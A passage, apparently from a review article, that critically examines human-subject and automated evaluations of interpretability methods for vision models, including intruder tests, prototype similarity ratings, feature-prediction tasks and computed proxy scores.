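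The naming test also had 30 participants. They first chose which set was more meaningful, four segments from one ACE group or four random segments from photographs of the same class. They picked the ACE group 95.6% of the time, then described it in one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Two randomly chosen participants would have given matching answers less than half the time. The answers may differ in level of detail, as the Berkeley drawings do. It is hard to say whether 56% is high, because Ghorbani and colleagues didn't ask people to name the hand-labelled concepts. Participants also saw the photographs that the segments came from, so the surroundings may have suggested some of the words.

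### What an intruder test can miss

An intruder test is good at detecting groups that contain many stray members. If one in ten segments in a group did not belong, about 41% of random sets of five would contain at least one stray, and participants would often have to choose between it and the real intruder. Scores near 99% make that many strays unlikely among the segments shown, provided that the strays look as out of place as the intruder.

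That condition matters because the choice of intruder determines how hard the question is. If a group mixes dog heads and cat heads and the intruder is a patch of lawn, almost everyone will find it, even though the group combines two kinds of animal. If the group contains only dog heads and the intruder is the head of a similar dog from another group, most people may fail. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the intruder only as conceptually different from the other images, so it is unclear how hard their test was.

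ACE sometimes produces groups that would be hard to distinguish. For one class, it separated wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces into three concepts, all with similarly high importance. People would easily spot a ship among pictures of wavy water, but might miss a piece of calm water. A test with both kinds of intruder could show whether people see the divisions that ACE makes.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a stricter test for CRAFT, a later method that also divides its concepts into sub-concepts. Participants saw five image crops, including an intruder from a different concept. Because all five came from the same class, participants could not identify the intruder just by noticing that it came from a different kind of photograph. People found both concepts and sub-concepts coherent. Results were slightly better for sub-concepts, but the improvement was significant only for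 non-experts.

Even when the test uses a hard intruder, a coherent group can be trivial. Five pieces of blue sky belong together, but people may learn nothing from them about how the classifier recognises an aeroplane. A coherent group can also be irrelevant to the classifier's decision. Ghorbani and colleagues expected asphalt to form a coherent group because it appears in almost every photograph of a police van, yet its importance score was low. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. An intruder test would give asphalt and jerseys similar scores if both looked uniform.

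The researchers therefore tested importance separately, without participants. When they removed the five most important concepts from photographs the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of them. Removing concepts in a random order caused fewer errors. People's judgements could not have provided this evidence about the network, although the altered photographs may have been unlike its training data.

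A low intruder score is ambiguous too. *An Image is Worth K Topics* (2025), which uses an intruder test for a method that sorts whole images into topics, notes that some topics depend on more than literal visual similarity, so people may not recognise the connection without specialist knowledge or a view of the whole topic. It treats the test only as a measure of coherence and recommends checking separately whether a topic is meaningful or useful.

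Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether Ghorbani and colleagues had tried having people do the clustering. Researchers could give participants mixed segments to sort, then compare the participants' groups with ACE's using the adjusted Rand index. This would take longer, but nobody would have to choose an intruder, and the results would show which of ACE's groups people merge or divide.

### When a model says two regions match

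Prototype models rely on a more specific claim about grouping, that a region of a photograph is similar to a learned image patch. ProtoPNet, a classifier of bird species, learns ten of these small patches, called prototypes, for each species. To classify a new photograph, it finds the region most similar to each prototype, scores each match for similarity and adds up the weighted scores for each species. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether one is present in the photograph. People who don't see the similarity between a region and its prototype can follow the arithmetic without understanding why the region counts as evidence.

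*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is a set of human tests for comparing different kinds of visual explanation. The project recruited 950 participants, 50 for each of its 19 studies. In the prototype studies, participants rated how similar each image region was to its prototype, from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). According to the supplementary material, the researchers hid the models' similarity scores so that these could not influence the ratings. For ProtoPNet, they also shuffled the order of the matches.

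For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable between images, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, where a negative value would mean agreement. The correlations were −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, neither statistically significant. Kim and colleagues concluded that the models' similarity scores differ from human judgements of similarity.

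The evidence about ProtoPNet is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The reported p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are what only ten data points would give, probably one for each position in the model's ranking. With ten points, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.63 to be statistically significant. The value of −0.52 is therefore compatible with considerable agreement, and a larger analysis could settle the question.

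Participants used similarity when they judged the predictions. In the ProtoPNet studies, they gave an average rating of 2.9 to matches for the species they thought was correct, and 2.0 or 2.1 to matches for species they rejected. If the model measures similarity differently than they do, they may therefore reject a prediction for reasons that have little to do with how the model made it.

Some of the mismatch may come from how the prototypes were displayed. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) object that HIVE marked prototypes with rectangles, which can include large areas the model barely responded to. Someone might compare two birds' wings when the model had matched the branches behind them. Davoodi and colleagues also consider ratings unreliable when people don't share an understanding of what each number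 means.

Davoodi and colleagues instead outlined the area where the activation exceeded 70%, and asked people to choose the better of two prototypes from different methods. They included ACE's concepts in the comparison. Choosing between two images avoids the rating scale. However, the instructions defined a good prototype as one that contains only relevant parts of the subject, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

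Better outlines can't solve the whole problem. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, reports that some matches still look dissimilar to people, and that it is unclear whether a similarity score reflects colour, shape or something else. Two people could both accept a match between a red wing and a red breast without knowing that the model had matched only the colour.

### Belief in wrong predictions

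HIVE also tested whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. Besides the two prototype models, the studies covered Grad-CAM and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions and displays it as a heatmap. Participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong. The researchers hid the class names so that people would have to rely on the explanations.

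| Method and images | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

On average, participants believed 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong, and attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to find support for what they already believe.

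However, every participant saw explanations, so the studies can't show how much the explanations raised trust. People may tend to assume that a computer is right. Kim and colleagues didn't include a group without explanations because the class names were hidden, so its members would have had nothing to judge. Another version of the Grad-CAM and BagNet studies added three example photographs of the predicted class, and participants still believed most of the wrong predictions. Showing another group the examples without the heatmaps would reveal what the heatmaps add. The last column of the table doesn't depend on such a comparison, and its small values show that some explanations barely helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

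In the main task, people saw explanations for four classes and had to choose the correct one, which they would do 25% of the time by guessing. This design meant that a general tendency to say "correct" could not affect the result. When the model had classified a bird correctly, participants chose the right class in 71.2% of cases with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, they chose the right class in 26.4% of cases with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. This task did not test the prototype models on wrong predictions.

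Grad-CAM may have scored high because the researchers put the four heatmaps on a common scale, which could make the class the model favoured stand out as the strongest. Choosing that class gives the right answer only when the model is right. In line with this, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps for wrong predictions identified the model's choice 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they identified the correct class.

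Participants nevertheless valued explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. A preference for models with explanations is therefore poor evidence that the explanations help people catch errors.

### Newer tests of discovered concepts

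*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) compared the concepts of its classifier, LCBM, with those of an earlier one, BotCL. In each of 18 questions, 72 participants had to find an intruder, choose an image to complete a set, or name a concept. With LCBM's concepts, accuracy was up to 25% higher for finding intruders and up to 64% higher for completing sets. Comparing two methods is more informative than comparing ACE's concepts with hand-labelled ones, since both of those scored almost perfectly, but it still tests mainly coherence.

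Other recent studies test coherence and relevance separately. In *Concept Retrieval* (2025), participants first identify the concept shared by a set of retrieved images, without seeing the image used for the search. They then say whether that concept is fully, partly or not at all present in another image, which may be the original, a rearranged version or a random one. The random image is a useful control, because a concept that people also find there may be too general to be informative. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) combines an intruder test for text with separate ratings of consistency and relevance to the task.

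Researchers have also begun to test links between groups. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train one sparse autoencoder on patches and another on whole images, then learn which patch features make up each image feature. In their study, 32 people saw an object name, such as "burrito", and said whether the highlighted regions were a valid part of it. They accepted the learned links more often than links based on how frequently two features were active together.

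Under the instructions, the whole object also counted as a valid part, so a link could pass without revealing any internal structure. Background counted as invalid, even if the model used it. Each method supplied only ten links, for different sets of objects, so some of the difference between methods may come from the objects.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the links' effect on predictions separately. Suppressing the "snake body" feature inside the snake's outline lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7 percentage points on average, while suppressing random features did almost nothing. But the change reached the prediction through the learned links, so the result shows that the links matter in the explanatory model. It doesn't show that the original network combines parts in the same way.

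Some studies still use no participants. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), for example, relies on existing human labels and a computed score. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a plan to release people's preferences for 1,000 pairs of neurons so that such scores are easier to check.

The most demanding recent test measures whether concepts help people predict the model's output. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the prediction task that Colin and colleagues had used for heatmaps in 2022, this time including ACE and CRAFT. Their method, VisionLogic, selects a few features whose contributions are enough to reproduce the model's prediction. It then blurs parts of the image until it finds a region whose blurring switches a feature off, and shows people that region.

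The analysis included 465 participants, who again predicted the model's output for new images shown without explanations. The table gives each group's average accuracy divided by the average accuracy of the group that never saw explanations, so 1.00 means the explanations didn't help.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
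| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

Almost everyone in the 2019 study found ACE's groups coherent, but in this study the groups gave people little or no help in predicting a model's behaviour. The two studies used different models and classes, so their results are not directly comparable, but they are a good reason not to treat an intruder score as a measure of understanding.

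VisionLogic did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT for the first two pairs of animals, but no method helped with the foxes. VisionLogic differs from the older methods in how it selects features, finds regions and displays them, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. To find out whether checking each region against the model made the explanations more useful, researchers could show people regions chosen by the same procedure but without the blurring test.

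## Asking people to predict where a feature will respond

People may agree that a group of image regions belongs together and still be unable to predict how the model will respond to a new photograph. To test whether people can predict the response of a single unit or feature, researchers can show them images that activate it strongly, ask how it will respond to a new image, and compare their answers with its actual response.

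### Choosing between two images

In a widely used version of this test, people choose between two photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tried it on units of GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network. The right of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activated a unit, and the left showed nine that activated it as little as possible. Two new photographs appeared between them, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and participants chose the one they thought would activate the unit strongly.

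Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the references were photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images, which a computer optimises to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Without any references they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they could not work out the answer from the two new photographs alone. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between lay participants and people who knew about such networks, which supports using ordinary crowd workers.

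In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel extended the test to nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not significant, and none of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

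These scores come from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs are the most extreme ones available. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose photographs from slightly less extreme parts of the unit's range, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. People can therefore recognise the images that activate a unit most without knowing much about how it responds to ordinary ones.

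### Answering by elimination

A participant can also pick the right photograph without knowing what activates the unit or making any sense of the strongly activating references. If the weakly activating references all show corn, and one of the two new photographs does too, the other one is probably the answer.

Some remarks in the first study hint that participants used elimination. Three participants told Borowski and colleagues that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions, and the researchers wrote that they were often surprised that people had found the correct image. But weakly activating images can also help legitimately, by showing what the strongly activating ones have in common, so these remarks don't show how often people used elimination.

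Colin and colleagues measured the problem in their 2026 study by repeating the test for two of the nine models. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the exact middle of each unit's range, which reveal little about the unit. Anyone who needed to understand the unit should have had to guess.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 83% | 80% |
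| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain from the informative references, in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Both groups scored significantly above 50%, and the baseline was higher for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, than for ViT-B/32, a transformer. Colin and colleagues conclude that the published ranking reverses once each model is compared with its own baseline, because the informative references helped people more with the transformer.

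That conclusion depends on subtracting the baseline. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 at most 46.4, so equal understanding would produce a larger gain for ViT-B/32. Suppose people recognise the feature in a share k of the trials and rely on elimination in the rest, where they succeed at the baseline rate b. Their accuracy is then k + (1 − k)b, so k = (accuracy − b)/(1 − b). The last row of the table lists k, and the two models are tied. The control experiment is good evidence against the published ranking but weak evidence for the opposite one. Nobody has measured the baselines of the other seven models in this way.

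Testing single units can also make a network's features look harder to understand than they are. In three experiments with 481 people in total, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared units with directions that the concept-discovery method CRAFT finds in the activations. The experiments included a control to reduce the elimination problem. People recognised the common pattern more reliably for the directions, especially in deeper layers. They found ResNet-50 easier to understand than VGG16, an older network, only when they were tested on directions. The researchers found that ResNet-50 mixes more patterns into each unit, which makes its features look harder to understand when only units are tested.

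An earlier variant did not let people rule out a whole photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of the same photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part. Participants chose the copy that they thought would activate the unit more strongly. They were right in 66% to 68% of trials with references and in 60% without any. Always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible scored 63%. People can therefore predict where a unit responds fairly well by assuming that it responds to the main object.

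### Clicking on a feature

In their 2026 comparison of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that people could not solve by eliminating a wrong photograph. In one, people clicked where they expected a feature to respond, and in the other they described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on each model's final activations.

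To choose comparable features, the researchers used the same 559 photographs for every model, each from a different broad category. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to the model's classification, excluding features active on more than 10% of all patches. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features. A pilot had shown that testing many features a few times each gives a more stable score for a model than testing a few features many times. The design is therefore suited to comparing models, but it gives little information about any single feature because each had only one to three trials on average.

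In each trial, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, with a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and records how the response changes. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, and their clicks were scored against a slightly blurred version of that photograph's RISE heatmap.

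The score has to be comparable between features that respond in one small spot and features that respond over a large area. It starts with the percentile rank of the clicked pixel, p, which is the share of pixels whose heatmap values are no higher. Let m be the percentile rank of the heatmap's average value. The score gives 0.5 to a click at the average and 1 to a click at the maximum, and falls towards 0 at the minimum, with straight lines in between:

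- below the average, score = 0.5 × p/m
- at or above the average, score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m)

If a feature responds to a dog's ear, a few very bright pixels on the ear pull up the heatmap's average, which might then lie at the 70th percentile. A click at the 85th percentile is halfway between the 70th percentile and the maximum, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30, or 0.75. A click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25. If the heatmap were more even and its average lay at the 50th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile would score 0.85.

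Random clicking would not average 0.5 on every heatmap, although Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level. In the ear example, 70% of random clicks would land below the heatmap's average and score 0.25 on average, while the other 30% would land above it and score 0.75. The expected score is 0.75 − m/2, where m is the share of random clicks that land below the average, which gives 0.40 here. A given percentile also earns a lower score as m rises, so this adjustment works against features with concentrated heatmaps.

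A more serious concern is that participants who learned nothing from the references could still click on the main object rather than at random, as in the test with the covered squares. Supervised training rewards a model for recognising that object, so supervised models' features may lie on it more often, which would raise their scores. Colin and colleagues ran their control with uninformative images on the forced-choice test but report no such control for clicking.

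Researchers could use the existing clicks for a partial check. Every photograph appears with three features from each model, so they could score a click meant for one feature against the heatmap of another. If the mismatched scores were nearly as high as the real ones, people would mostly have been clicking on places that matter for any feature.

### Describing a feature

In the second task, participants wrote a one-sentence description of a feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues collected about 900 descriptions of 300 features for each model.

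They scored the descriptions in two ways. For plausibility, they used CLIP, a model trained to give matching texts and images similar vectors. The score is the average cosine similarity between the vector for a description and the vectors for small crops around the strongest response in each of the nine photographs. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and pairing texts with images from other features gave an average of 0.19. For agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

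Neither score tests a description against the feature itself. If the crops show dogs' ears but the feature responds only to their pointed tips, "dog ears" could get a high plausibility score, and everyone might agree on it. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the CLIP score is a stand-in, because there is no reliable way to check a sentence against a feature in the models they tested.

Researchers can indirectly check a person's description of a feature by asking them to use it to predict where the feature will respond. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to describe two sparse autoencoder features and then predict their activations in new images. Most people identified the features as "branches" and "water", but their predictions correlated with the actual activations at only 0.51 and 0.63 on average, and people differed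 widely.

The test also included six images in which the feature was not active. Only seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of these, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions. With two features and 16 people, the study is too small to show how common such problems are. The clicking task had no images of this kind, because Colin and colleagues only used photographs in which the feature mattered. Someone could therefore learn to click on a dog's ear without knowing that the feature doesn't respond to cats' ears.

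### How the six models compared

The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The models were two supervised transformers, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, and four foundation models about the same size as ViT-B. Foundation models learn from very large general datasets for use in many tasks. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns to match images with text. The table gives median click scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The second column scores the same clicks against heatmaps from HSIC, a different attribution method.

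| Model | Click score, RISE | Click score, HSIC | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

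With the original heatmaps, every foundation model scored significantly below ViT-B. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size. They report that changing the heatmaps leaves the models' ranking broadly the same.

Some of that order changes with HSIC. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, ViT-S drops from second to fourth, and SigLIP replaces DINOv2 in last place. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP therefore look fairly reliable, but the advantage of supervised models over CLIP and DINOv3 depends heavily on which computed heatmap the clicks are scored against. This choice matters more because participants studied RISE heatmaps before clicking and may have learned what RISE tends to highlight.

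The description scores support the supervised models more consistently. Using CLIP as the scorer created an obvious conflict, since the same version of CLIP was one of the six models under test. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other models. The two supervised transformers took the top two places every time, but CLIP fell from third to fifth with one of the scorers, BLIP.

Each result also depends on the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the supervised models' activations, compared with 80% for DINOv2 and 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues argue that these differences don't explain the models' ranking, because ViT-S and ViT-B were reconstructed almost equally well but had different click scores. However, participants saw only features that the autoencoder had captured. If the variation that the autoencoder missed in a supervised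 model is harder to understand, the test overstates how understandable that model is.

The choice of features made less difference. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, 50% to 84% of the original features reappeared. Using only those features changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than the other four.

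### What the high-scoring models have in common

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that correlate with the click scores across the six models.

| Property of the model | Correlation with click score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Locality of its features | 0.91 | 0.011 |
| Match with coarse human similarity judgements (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.036 |
| Match with coarse human similarity judgements (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.110 |
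| Match with fine human similarity judgements (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | 0.418 |
| Grouping patches of the same object | 0.12 | 0.820 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | −0.48 | 0.333 |
| Segmenting scenes | −0.54 | 0.273 |

Locality measures how concentrated a feature's response is in a few pixels. For a heatmap of n pixels, it equals (√n − A/B)/(√n − 1), where A is the sum of the pixel values and B is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the values 1, 1, 1, 1 give 0, the values 1, 1, 0, 0 give 0.59, and the values 1, 0, 0, 0 give 1. A concentrated response plausibly makes a feature easier to find, because people can see which part of each example matters.

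The measure ignores where the bright pixels are, so it scores two pixels in opposite corners as just as local as two neighbours. Colin and colleagues therefore also measured how well each heatmap compresses, since compact bright areas compress better than scattered ones. Compressibility correlated in the expected direction with all three interpretability scores, but only the correlation with agreement between descriptions was significant.

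The correlation of 0.91 may also be partly due to the shared heatmaps, because RISE supplied both the locality measure and the answer key for the clicks. Locality also correlated strongly with plausibility (0.99), which doesn't use the heatmap as an answer key, although RISE determined where to crop the photographs. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link in their 2023 data between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood the unit. They compared single units in a forced-choice test, while Colin and colleagues compared average scores for whole models. Both results could be correct, because a property can distinguish models without predicting which features within a model people will understand.

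The coarse similarity judgements come from tasks in which people pick the odd one out of three images. When the images show a buffalo, a spider and some grass, the choice depends on broad categories. Fine judgements concern smaller differences, such as those between two species of butterfly. Colin and colleagues suggest that people understand a model's features better when the model organises the world into the same broad categories as they do.

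The evidence for this is weaker than for locality. The 2026 study reports 0.84 as a rank correlation, but that figure matches an ordinary correlation calculated from the alignment scores listed for each model in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre). Correlating the ranks instead gives 0.77, which is not significant for six models. The second set of coarse judgements, Levels, didn't give a significant result either.

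Every row of the table has a wide margin of error because the study used only six models. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.38 to 0.99 for locality and −0.77 to 0.85 for grouping. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate properties that tend to occur together, such as locality and coarse alignment.

### Human-like grouping without understandable features

The interval for grouping is so wide that the study can't rule out a strong link between grouping and interpretability. Still, DINOv2 shows that a model can do well on grouping and poorly on interpretability. It predicted people's response times in the two-dot task better than the supervised transformers did. On the object-binding benchmark of Li and colleagues, the DINOv2 model about the size of ViT-B scored 87.5%, ahead of a larger supervised transformer. Yet DINOv2's features were among the hardest for people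 to locate, whichever heatmap was used to score their answers.

The clicking task requires single features that people can recognise from one photograph to the next, but a model can group patches well within each photograph without having such features. Colin and colleagues observe that the features of foundation models tend to spread over larger areas and combine local detail with the surrounding scene. A feature that responds to a dog on a lawn could help a model group the dog's patches but leave a person unsure whether to click on the dog or the grass.

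The two abilities can also occur together, as they do in DINOv3. It did best of the models on the two-dot task, and its click score was 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's with the original heatmaps and 7.5 points higher with HSIC. Its training explicitly encourages local features, which fits the correlation with locality. But DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in its training data and other methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

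### Confidence and accuracy

Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but they agreed with one another least about what those features represented. A research team that chose a model by confidence ratings would have picked DINOv2 over ViT-B.

The differences in confidence were small, from 3.38 to 3.68 on a five-point scale, and ViT-B came second, so the result is better evidence that confidence fails to distinguish these models than that people are systematically most confident about the worst one. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, however, people were both more accurate and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images. Confidence may be a reasonable guide to which presentation of the same network helps people more, but a poor guide to which network has clearer features.

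### Training DINOv2 on human judgements

*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, used the clicking task to compare DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on human similarity judgements. It included DINOv3 as a second comparison and analysed responses from 119 participants.

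| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Match with NIGHTS judgements | Click score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1 |
| DINOv2, aligned | 77.0% | 95.5% | 86.8 |

The aligned model scored significantly higher than the other two, and about as high as the supervised ViT-B did in the larger study. The difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was not significant in this experiment. Alignment also made the model 7 percentage points less accurate at classifying photographs.

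The result seems to conflict with the table of correlations. The NIGHTS judgements are fine-grained, and across the six models, those that matched fine-grained judgements better did not have higher click scores. One possible explanation is that the six models hardly differed on NIGHTS, with scores between 83.5% and 87.8%. The extra training raised the score to 95.5%, far outside that range, so an effect could appear here that did not show up among the original models.

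The training may also have worked by making the features more local. Colin and colleagues noticed that the aligned model's features covered smaller areas, depended less on the rest of the scene and looked simpler. If locality helps people, human judgements may be only one way of producing it. Researchers could test this by training two more copies of DINOv2. One would get the same amount of training on the same images, but with the human answers shuffled. The other would be trained with a reward for local features and no human answers.

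## Replacing human judges with computed scores

Testing every feature in a network with human participants is too expensive. The 2023 comparison of nine vision models, in which people predicted the responses of 767 units, cost about $12,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) estimates that testing every unit in 835 models this way would cost more than a billion dollars.

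An automatic proxy is a computed score used in place of human judgement. It requires only computing time, so researchers can apply it to every unit, or repeatedly while a network is still training. But a proxy is useful only if it roughly matches the judgements people would make, including for models that no participant has judged.

### The machine interpretability score

An early attempt, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), used LPIPS, which measures how similar two images look by comparing their activations in a trained convolutional network. A program used this measure to play the forced-choice game from the human studies, picking whichever new photograph was more similar to one of the nine strongly activating references. Its choices matched people's fairly well for the early layers of ResNet-50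 (scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance) but less well for later layers, so Klindt and colleagues limited their further analysis to an early layer.

The machine interpretability score of Zimmermann and colleagues uses a newer similarity measure, DreamSim. DreamSim combines several vision models, which its developers trained further to match people's judgements of how similar images are. The score for a unit takes four steps:

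1. Take two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly.
2. For each photograph, calculate its average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating ones.
3. Convert the difference between the two results into a probability of choosing the right photograph. Equal results give 0.5, and a large lead for the right photograph gives a value near 1.
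4. Repeat this for 20 pairs of photographs and average the probabilities.

Suppose a unit responds to dogs' ears. The correct photograph has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating references and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, so its score is the difference, 0.30. The wrong photograph has average similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, so its score is −0.10. The program favours the correct photograph because its score is 0.40 higher.

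Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only one parameter, which determines how quickly the probability rises with the lead, using 5% of the units that people had already judged. They then compared the scores with the human results from 2023, in which about 30 people had judged each unit. The correlation was 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for single units. They estimated the noise ceiling for single units at 0.82, so the score predicts people's accuracy almost as well as the human data allow.

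They also tested predictions about units that nobody had judged. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and 236 new participants played the game. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation in the new data was 0.85, but choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise the correlation, so this doesn't mean the score worked better than before.

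One drawback of the close match with people is that the program can also succeed by elimination when the wrong photograph closely resembles the weakly activating references. Researchers could measure this effect with little effort by recalculating every score with uninformative references, as Colin and colleagues did with people for two models.

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the score for more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores, and the same trend appeared during training.

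People had judged units from only nine models, so the comparison of 835 models assumes that DreamSim works equally well for the rest. If the units of accurate models respond to distinctions that people notice but DreamSim misses, those models' scores would be too low. The models' average scores fall in such a narrow range that even a small error of this kind could change the ranking.

### Automated odd-one-out tests

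*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) applies the same idea to odd-one-out tests. A similarity model such as DreamSim or LPIPS replaces the participants and picks the image that doesn't belong with the images that most strongly activate a unit or a sparse autoencoder feature. If the model can easily separate the odd image, the others are consistent with one another. The method needs no written description of the feature, which is useful for visual patterns that are hard to put into words.

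A second test, cross-odd-one-out, estimates how many different concepts a set of features covers. This matters because a dictionary of a thousand features that all respond to fur could get a perfect score for consistency while covering only one concept.

The conference abstract that introduces *AutoPsych* gives no figures for how well it agrees with people. DreamSim's success in the forced-choice game is only indirect support, because that game compares strongly and weakly activating images, whereas an odd-one-out test can use an outsider that closely resembles the other images. As with intruder tests on people, the difficulty depends on how researchers choose the outsider. To check agreement directly, researchers would need to give people and the similarity model the same sets, including hard ones, and see whether both make the same choices.

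### Predicting how people will rate an explanation

PASTA replaces people's ratings of explanations with computed scores. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, first collected 633,000 ratings from 24 trained annotators. The explanations came from 20 methods applied to 1,000 images and included heatmaps and lists of concepts. Five annotators answered each of six questions about an explanation on a five-point scale.

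To predict a rating, PASTA places the heatmap over the photograph and passes the result through the image encoder of a model such as CLIP or SigLIP. If the explanation is a list of concepts, PASTA turns it into a sentence and uses the text encoder instead. A small network learns to predict the most common of the five ratings from the encoder's output and the class label. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the predictions on images and explanation methods absent from the training data.

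The table gives the rank correlation between the SigLIP version's predictions and the most common rating. The last column gives the same correlation for a randomly chosen annotator's ratings.

| Question about the explanation | PASTA | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the class? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
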